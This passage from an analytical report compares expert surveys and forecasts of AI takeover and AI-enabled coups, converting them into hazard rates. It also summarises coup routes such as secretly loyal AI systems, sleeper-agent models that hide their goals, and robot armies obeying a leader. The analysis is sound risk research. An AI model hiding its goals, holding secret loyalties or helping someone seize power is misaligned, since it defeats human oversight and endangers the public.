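The effect of a broader guest list on the median is harder to predict. Another critic named five groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. More academics would probably lower the median, but more people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably raise it. A broader list would almost certainly increase the spread, which is already wide.

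The complaint about memos mainly concerned a different question, how the field should spend its resources. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to take over, and several widely read memos had argued for that. The organisers replied that they had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. They admitted they didn't have full data on this. They could check by comparing early answers with late ones. The memos probably affected the probabilities less, since most attendees would have had a view on those for years.

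Selection also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because people who think it is a century away seldom work in AI safety. Correcting for this would probably change the risk estimates very little. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates.

### Two earlier surveys

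Two older surveys of the same community got very different answers only nine months apart. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported on an August 2020 poll of AI safety and governance researchers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI polled people working on long-term AI risk.

| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median (percent) | Mean (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
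| Clarke and colleagues | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10 | 23 |
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 of 135 | The same, within 50 years | 5 | 12 |
| Bensinger | 44 of about 117 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30 | 40 |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25 | 34 |

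Bensinger also asked about a drastically worse future caused by too little technical safety research, and the median was 20 percent.

Clarke and colleagues' question should have produced a higher figure than Bensinger's because it also covered catastrophes from deliberate misuse of AI. One reason it didn't is the choice of respondents. At least five of Bensinger's 44 respondents worked at MIRI, and their mean answer was 80 percent, while only one of Clarke and colleagues' respondents named MIRI as their employer. But leaving out those five would only lower Bensinger's mean from 40 to about 35 percent.

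The way the questions were asked may explain more. Clarke and colleagues had people choose from a list of probabilities that started at 0.0001 percent and had fourteen options below 10 percent but only two above 90. Such a list could make low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but the word "drastically" in his question was vague. Some readers took it to mean losing nearly all the value of the future, while Bensinger thought a loss of 10 percent was enough. One respondent answered 50 percent, then added that the answer would be more like 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading.

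Shortly before sending the survey, Bensinger had also argued publicly that the risk was high, and he warned that this might have influenced some answers. He knew the field well and had once predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim much like his question about safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in roughly that group (58 percent) did.

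### Five ways it could happen

Clarke and colleagues also asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

- "Superintelligence": a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Influence-seeking: many AI systems learn to seek influence by accident, and humanity dies out or permanently loses all influence over the future.
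- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue targets such as profit or reported crime instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence.
- War: developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the mean was between 15 and 18 percent. "Other scenarios" received the largest share, with a median of 20 percent and a mean of 25 percent, and for the most part nobody had publicly described them.

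Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. Nearly two thirds of them gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* adds that respondents worried somewhat more about scenarios from their own line of work. Policy researchers gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more weight to AI systems with the wrong goals. A survey with more technical researchers would therefore give a higher probability of AI takeover relative to other AI catastrophes, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

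The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50 percent, which is the most useful result for a takeover model. Multiplying that by the 5 percent chance of catastrophe within 50 years gives 2.5 percent by 2070, about half of Carlsmith's original figure for takeover by the same date. This estimate is rough because medians don't multiply exactly and the third scenario involves losing only some influence. The definition of catastrophe was also very broad and was meant to include even a nuclear war that well-behaved AI would have prevented, so some of the 5 percent may be the risk of having too little AI.

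### Does knowledge raise concern?

If specialists are worried because they know more, a modeller should give their numbers extra weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether people who know more also worry more. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded the survey.

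Field found two camps. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The camps reflect correlations between answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

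Respondents also rated how well they knew some terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as their own survival. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

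Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, showing people the arguments should make them more worried. Field tested this by giving each person one of four short texts at random, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took under five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

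The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had far more exposure, a median of 80 hours, and their median forecast barely moved. This shows that people can understand the arguments well and stay unconvinced, but not how a newcomer would react, because the sceptics already held firm views. Specialists also sometimes become less worried about a particular danger. Sixty-nine percent of Clarke and colleagues' respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field, though some may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first.

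Reading about extinction risk from AI led the mathematician Tim Gowers to take it more seriously, though he is too uncertain to argue for any particular view of it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls avoiding the subject for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. After agreeing to advise a new AI safety institute, he read up on the subject and realised that specialists had long ago answered his objections. But he started reading because the stakes seemed high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be, so some concern came before the knowledge. His earlier avoidance could also produce a correlation like Field's, if other people who fear being persuaded stay away from the arguments and remain uninformed and unworried.

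Field's correlation could also come almost entirely from the safety researchers, of whom there were at most about ten. They mostly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and the others averaged 1.2, with an overall standard deviation of 1.4, the differences between the two groups would alone produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are also usually concerned about it before they start.

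This kind of selection can greatly change a survey's result. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments equally carefully and become equally well informed. Nine hundred conclude that the risk is 2 percent, and 100 conclude that it is 30 percent. Sixty of the more worried group then go to work in AI safety, along with ten of the others. The median estimate among these 70 specialists would be 30 percent, compared with 2 percent among all 1,000 people.

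Both effects are probably real, and existing surveys can't measure their sizes. An organiser could offer a term-long AI safety course to a random half of a group of new machine learning students, then ask both halves for probabilities a year later. Comparing their answers would show how much of the specialists' concern comes from learning the arguments, though not whether the arguments are right.

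### National security specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 people in national security between April and July 2026, including current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. Nearly a quarter had worked in government for at least 20 years, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on extreme risks from AI, supported the project.

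Thirty-three percent of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. This outcome is closer to a definition of takeover than those most survey questions describe. But the 33 percent is a share of people, so a modeller who used it as a probability would repeat the mistake that the Forecasting Research Institute made with its progress scenarios. If "expected" means a probability above 50 percent, the average probability must be at least about 17 percent, but most respondents gave such a loss of control a probability of 50 percent or less.

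The Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. Forty percent of respondents put it at 5 percent or more, so the median was presumably below 5 percent. The LEAP experts' median for 2050 was 2 percent for a catastrophe about 80 times as large, so the national security group doesn't seem much more alarmed about mass death.

The published shares don't show whether many of these specialists expect AI to take control without killing millions, because everyone who expected a loss of control could also be among the 40 percent. Their top concern was misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72 percent ranked among the three greatest threats to American national security.

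### Personal estimates from AI companies

In September 2026, AI researchers' own estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI made the news. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low but was worried about future systems that improve themselves.

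Hubinger's figure has a date and a clear outcome, so it is easy to convert to a hazard rate. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year. But it is a different kind of evidence from a survey answer, because a survey organiser knows how many people received the question and can compare those who replied with those who didn't. Nobody knows how many of Hubinger's colleagues would have given a much lower figure but saw no reason to post it.

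People who give public estimates also aren't all estimating the same thing. Some mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so an average of their figures wouldn't be the probability of any particular outcome. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected figures ranging from the 10–25 percent given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the 99.99 percent given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

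Some of the statements were conditional. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The first statement bears on one step of a takeover model, but it includes no number and no probability that companies will go ahead without better alignment.

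Unlike most survey respondents, these researchers have the advantage of seeing AI models before the public does. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If so, inside knowledge may be making people more worried, but the most worried people may also be the ones who stay and rise in safety teams. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff, sorted by seniority and type of work, could check Marks's claim. LEAP can't do this well because employees of the top AI labs were less likely to accept its invitations.

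Critics suspected a marketing ploy because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but that doesn't fit Coxon, who had left and was accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence would also be unlikely to attract investors. A more serious problem for a modeller is that "10 percent" is ambiguous. Axios points out that people inside a lab can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear something like Boeing's head of safety giving a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

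### Harford's objection and the best reply

The economist and columnist Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), doubts that exchanging estimates of the probability of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Forecasters can normally learn by setting a deadline and checking the result, but they can't do this when the forecast is that everyone will be dead. People also make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as getting attention or building a reputation.

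Harford also argues that even a correct number may not help. He describes a computer company that sold mainframes. It carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about the important question of whether customers would want laptops and games consoles instead. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of AI catastrophe was 10 percent still wouldn't know whether to guard against a rogue AI system or a war.

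*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that choosing a reference class for such events comes down to the analyst's intuition. Some critics think the danger is very high. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that a useful probability should depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have completely different models of the world. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer who both gave Carlsmith a total of 2 percent are an example of the second problem.

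These objections are strong against a bare P(doom) but much weaker against a forecast with a date, a defined outcome and stated conditions. Clarke and colleagues' scenarios, for instance, address Harford's question about what form the catastrophe would take. Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, accepts percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence, not measured odds. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that probabilities help people to reason about events without a clear reference class and to stake their reputations on what they say.

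The best reply to Harford is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. A government that spends nothing on preventing takeover is treating the risk as too small to matter, and uncertainty about the probability justifies neither that nor panic. A rough number is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would reduce the probability of takeover by a tenth, and the government values avoiding takeover at $100 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.1 percent, so the government would pay for it whether it put the probability at 1 percent or 25 percent.

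If the programme cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10 percent. The two governments would then make opposite decisions, and they could not use any survey of specialists to determine which of their numbers to trust.

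## Estimates of power grabs by people

No published survey seems to have asked experts directly how likely a person or small group is to use AI to seize power. Forty-three of the 59 respondents at the 2026 summit wanted more work on the subject, and AI Impacts found strong concern about authoritarian rulers using AI, but neither result is a probability. The published probabilities are for related events, such as a democracy turning authoritarian, so a modeller has to judge how much each event has in common with an AI-enabled power grab.

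### Three routes to a coup

People asked a vague question about power grabs will probably estimate the likelihood of the kind they can picture, so a good question has to cover every plausible kind. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes three routes, all of which reduce a plotter's need for human supporters.

One way a leader could seize power is by building a loyal AI workforce, openly and perhaps legally. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders government departments to use AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the order. In another, an army racing to match a rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which to obey when the two conflict.

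AI systems with secret loyalties appear to serve the law or the public but actually work for one person, such as a chief executive whose AI designs successors that are also loyal to that executive. Foreign governments could also try to plant such loyalties. One compromised system can be copied into a whole workforce. Researchers have built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

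The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or outmanoeuvre political opponents. They could build their own autonomous weapons, so they wouldn't need the army to have adopted AI first. They might not need many weapons, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

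These routes reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army, and a chief executive could use advanced AI to hide secret loyalties from inspectors. A modeller who added up experts' separate estimates for each route would therefore count some coups twice.

The word "coup" also needs a definition. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that scholars often distinguish military coups, in which officers take power suddenly, from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until nothing can restrain them. His example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. That change has no clear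 date, so a survey question with a deadline needs a rule for when an executive coup is complete.

### One author's ten percent

In the same interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover.

He used a short version of Carlsmith's method. He thinks it fairly likely that a handful of companies will build superintelligent AI and that their chief executives, who face few effective checks, will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work, since armies look for spies and review the designs of their weapons. Two uncertain steps at 40 percent each would give 16 percent, and he settled on a rough range around 10 percent.

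While explaining this, Davidson began to think the number should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage the coup and he might need to add the two risks together. If each route had a 10 percent chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 19 percent. His estimate could therefore nearly double in the course of one answer, even though he had already written a report on the subject.

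The estimate also has no date, so it can't serve as an anchor point, and it covers only the United States. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk because their leaders have already done at least half of the work of seizing power. A coup there might look more like the existing system becoming permanent, though. A model of power grabs anywhere in the world would need a higher figure than a model of the United States alone.

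*Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, concerns something closer to the company route. In late 2025 the forecast was 6 percent, based on 59 people's predictions. This question does have a time limit, but the five years start only when AGI arrives. A company with secretly loyal systems inside a national army could also stage a coup without being a military power, and a company could build up forces with its government's approval.

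### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The closest thing to a large expert survey on power grabs by people is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI, including "power centralization". In a Delphi study, organisers question experts several times and show them one another's anonymous answers between rounds.

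In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, along with the reasons but not the names, and could revise their answers. They did the same in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues, and the written reasons can clear up misunderstandings about what a question means. But the histograms can also act as anchors, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been in the first.

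Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm by September 2030 for five of the risks.

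| Risk | Business as usual (percent) | Pragmatic mitigations (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 18 | 11 |
| AI misalignment | 17 | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17 | 7 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems have abilities, such as deception, political strategy, hacking and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.

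These probabilities are high for a five-year period, but the threshold of $100 billion in losses is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The LEAP experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a probability of only 0.3 percent, but that survey defined a catastrophe as killing more than 800 million people.

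The answer format may also have raised the numbers. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, even in one that should get almost none. Even with mitigations, each of the 24 risks received at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 71 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because the risks are linked and nobody estimated the total. Still, it seems very unlikely that many of the experts would have given a total near that high.

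Selection could also have pushed the figures up. Some participants nominated themselves, and all of them rated the risks in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement. An average of 18 percent therefore doesn't mean that the typical expert gave a figure near 18 percent.

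The fall from 18 to 11 percent isn't an estimate of any particular policy's effect, because the organisers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short. One expert may have imagined stricter competition law, and another may have imagined audits for secret loyalties.

### Why concentrated power is not a coup

The study defined power centralisation as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A company that legally earned a tenth of the world's income by selling better AI than anyone else would fit that definition.

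*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes military power grabs from economic concentration. In a military power grab, someone gains control of automated armed forces through hacking, hidden instructions or political office. In economic concentration, a country or company turns a temporary lead in AI into lasting dominance. The difference matters because people can still use their government to tax or break up a very rich company, but after a successful coup they no longer have a government that would do so.

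A power grab might also happen without increasing inequality or causing $100 billion in losses. For example, a plotter could seize a country without bloodshed, run its economy well and share the proceeds widely.

Some of the experts probably had coups in mind, since the harm scale listed "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as an example of a catastrophe. But an expert who imagined a plotter hacking an army's robots could have counted that under weapons and cyberattacks, or under dangerous capabilities. The 18 percent therefore includes many outcomes that aren't power grabs and leaves out some that are, so a modeller can't use it as an upper or lower limit.

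Concentration still matters in a model because it makes coups easier. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, because that project's leaders would have exclusive access to it. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research organisation, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. In 362 responses from spring 2026, 46 percent expected only two or three, and 54 percent expected dozens.

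Few people chose the middle of the scale, so an average score would match almost nobody's answer. Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or older. The older group made up 41 percent of the people who gave their age, so a younger panel would probably have reversed the majority.

CFR also reports that 75 percent of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Leverage can be lawful, as when a company threatens to move its data centres abroad. Both figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. They are most useful as a reason to ask experts how likely a power grab is if one project is far ahead, and how likely it is if a dozen are level.

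### Democracies that turn authoritarian

In Wave 9 of LEAP, the monthly expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. It used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which currently classifies two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

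With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay at about two. Assuming rapid AI progress to 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the total to four or more, and a 5 percent chance that the total would be five or more. Panellists with high forecasts argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

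A modeller who wants the risk for one country has to make further assumptions. If all eight democracies had the same independent 12 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be a 25 percent chance that at least two did and a 6 percent chance that at least three did, very close to the experts' answers. But democracies may well fail together, for example because they all buy the same surveillance systems. The lowest average risk that fits the answers comes from a 20 percent chance that exactly two fall, a 5 percent chance that exactly three fall and no chance that only one does:

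(0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 3)/8 = 0.069, or about 7 percent per country.

The answers imply an average risk of at least 7 percent by 2040 under rapid progress, if China and Russia stay authoritarian and the same ten countries remain the largest economies. Applying that average to each country would be a mistake, since few experts would give India and Canada the same figure.

This is still not the probability of an AI-enabled power grab, because a democracy can become authoritarian through ordinary politics, without AI. The question also misses some power grabs. A coup in a smaller country wouldn't change the count, and neither would one in China or Russia, which Davidson considers especially vulnerable. The index also has a category for "hybrid regimes", between democracy and authoritarianism, so a president could escape most limits on the office without the country counting as authoritarian.

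### How accurate such forecasts have been

Nobody can check the 2040 forecasts yet, but Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has collected expert forecasts of smaller political events for years. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares these forecasts with what happened. It covers 69 events that would clearly have been bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that kills more than ten people. The average event had 254 expert forecasts.

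The experts were much too pessimistic. On average they gave these events a 45 percent chance, but only 22 percent of them happened. The gap was widest for the October 2024 forecasts, where the figures were 44 and 11 percent.

The size of the error depended on the forecast. When individual experts gave probabilities below 10 percent, those probabilities averaged 5 percent and the events happened 3 percent of the time. Events they rated at 40 to 50 percent happened less than a quarter of the time, and events they rated above 90 percent happened 61 percent of the time.

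The experts were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent. An analyst can therefore improve the forecasts by taking the median and adjusting it for the experts' past pessimism. To measure accuracy, Little used the average squared error, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The individual forecasts scored 0.20, and the adjusted medians scored 0.10.

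Bright Line Watch's experts predicted about twice as many events as happened, but halving the LEAP experts' 25 percent for that reason would be too large a correction. The 69 events all concerned one country, and most would have happened within a few years. The events also weren't independent. If Donald Trump had narrowly lost in 2024 and refused to accept it, several might have happened together. Political scientists have overestimated damage to democracy, but LEAP's experts have underestimated AI progress. A forecast of an AI-enabled power grab depends on both, so the errors might partly cancel out.

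Little's results by field are also relevant to whom to survey about power grabs. Specialists in American politics made the best forecasts, though even they overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Respondents from outside political science did only slightly better than someone who always answers 50 percent. AI experts know more than political scientists about what loyal robots could do, but may be poor at predicting how courts, officers and voters would react.

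Bright Line Watch has since asked a question that comes closer to a completed executive coup. In July 2026 it surveyed 568 political scientists about the American political system in 2032. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports that, on average, they gave an 8 percent probability to the outcome in which voters can no longer remove the country's leaders and nothing effectively limits those leaders' power, and another 27 percent to unfair elections with weak checks.

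The 8 percent estimate has a date and a fairly clear outcome, which makes it a more useful anchor than Davidson's 10 percent, but the question didn't mention AI. About 1 percent of the experts thought the description already fitted the United States, so some of them interpreted it very broadly. If the experts overestimated this outcome in the same proportion as other events they rated below 10 percent, the adjusted figure would be about 5 percent.

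Pessimism may be less of a mistake than it was. Bright Line Watch also tracks 37 possible events that would erode American democracy in 2025 and 2026, and 11 of them had happened by August 2026, with more than four months left. Forecasters on Metaculus were still giving one of the 11 a 7 percent chance months after it had happened. The question was about military leaders entering politics, and a former vice admiral had met its terms by starting a campaign for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Two AI forecasting systems identified the event that the human forecasters had missed. If forecasters can miss a public candidacy, they could easily disagree about whether a slow executive coup has taken place.

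### Counting past coups

The simplest estimate of the risk of a coup ignores AI and uses the historical rate. The Cline Center's data show an average of nearly six realised coups a year. If these were spread evenly over about 190 countries, each country would have a 3 percent chance of a coup per year and a 35 percent chance of at least one in the next 14 years.

That average is useless for Canada and too low for some other countries. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Syria an 80 percent chance, Haiti 67 percent, and Mali and Libya 60 percent each. Davidson notes that coups are very rare in robust democracies, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

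A record with no coups can't show that the risk is zero. Suppose 20 democracies had each gone 80 years without a military coup, a total of 1,600 country-years. If the true rate were 0.19 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no coups in that time. A modeller could therefore defend an estimate of up to about 2.6 percent per country over 14 years, as long as the conditions that prevented coups in the past continue.

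Advanced AI could change those conditions. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers expect them to succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight each other or end up on the losing side, so plotters seize the radio station, announce that the army supports them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest don't know that most soldiers oppose the coup. In the United States, soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution, which makes such a bluff very hard to pull off.

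Robot soldiers would have no such expectations unless somebody built them in. Davidson thinks a plotter might need secret control of only a tenth of them if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI could also make it easier to hold on to power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because the rest of society was so dissatisfied with its rule. A ruler with an AI workforce would have less reason to care about that dissatisfaction.

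The historical rate isn't a safe minimum either, because AI could make some coups harder. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders would be less useful to a plotter than conscripts who are afraid to disobey. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control each robot while another company's AI can shut it down, so that a plotter would have to compromise both. A modeller can reasonably use past coups to estimate the risk for the years before armies and governments depend on AI. For later years, the modeller would need to ask experts how likely governments are to adopt such safeguards, and how likely a coup is with and without them.

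## Fitting a model to the survey answers

A dozen or so published numbers could anchor a model of AI takeover or AI-enabled power grabs, but few of them measure either event. The table lists the main ones and what each measures.

| Measures | Event | Group | Condition | By | Median (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to AI | Carlsmith, 2021 | None | 2070 | 5.4 (one person) |
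| Takeover | The same | Superforecasters, 2023 | None | 2070 | 0.5 (product of medians) |
| Deaths | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1, 5, 10 |
| Deaths | The same | LEAP experts, 2026 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3, 2, 5 |
| Deaths | The same | LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08, 1, 2 |
| Deaths | The same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01, 0.73, 2.13 |
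| Deaths | AI causes human extinction | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.0001, 0.03, 0.38 |
| Deaths | The same | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.02, 1.1, 3 |
| Deaths or takeover | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 2123 | 5 |
| Deaths or takeover | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | Summit attendees, 2026 | None | 2100 | 25 |
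| Political change | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian | LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 2040 | 25 |
| Political change | American voters can no longer remove their leaders | Political scientists, 2026 | None | 2032 | 8 (mean) |

Only two rows in the table give a probability of takeover, and neither is a survey median. The 5.4 percent is Carlsmith's own estimate, and the 0.5 percent is the product of five separate superforecaster medians, so no superforecaster actually gave that figure. The LEAP experts' forecasts are better for fitting a model because they are recent and cover three dates under stated conditions, but they are forecasts of deaths. A takeover model built on them has to convert deaths into takeovers, and that conversion matters about as much as the choice of experts.

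### From medians to hazard rates

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the LEAP forecasts in May and June 2026, so the clock starts in mid-2026, four and a half years before the end of 2030. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative probabilities at two dates t₁ and t₂, the average hazard rate between them is

h = ln[(1 − F₁)/(1 − F₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

Under rapid progress, the experts' median probability is 1 percent for 2030 and 5 percent for 2050. The natural logarithm of 0.99/0.95 is 0.0412, and dividing that by 20 years gives a rate of about 0.21 percent a year. The other rates follow in the same way.

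| Average hazard (percent a year) | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| No assumption about progress | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Slow progress | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Under rapid progress, the hazard stays nearly level until 2050 and then halves. Under slow progress, it more than doubles after 2030, once the scenario no longer limits how fast AI improves.

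These rates are averages, and the medians don't determine how the risk is spread within each period. A hazard of 0.21 percent a year for 20 years adds up to about the same total as 2 percent a year for two years and nothing for the other 18. Rounding adds more uncertainty. If the experts' 5 percent for 2050 is rounded from a value between 4 and 6 percent, the hazard between 2030 and 2050 could be from 0.15 to 0.26 percent a year.

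A single figure for 2100 leaves far more open. Globaia converts such figures by assuming the same risk in each of 75 years. If P is the probability by 2100 and p is the yearly risk, then

1 − P = (1 − p)^75.

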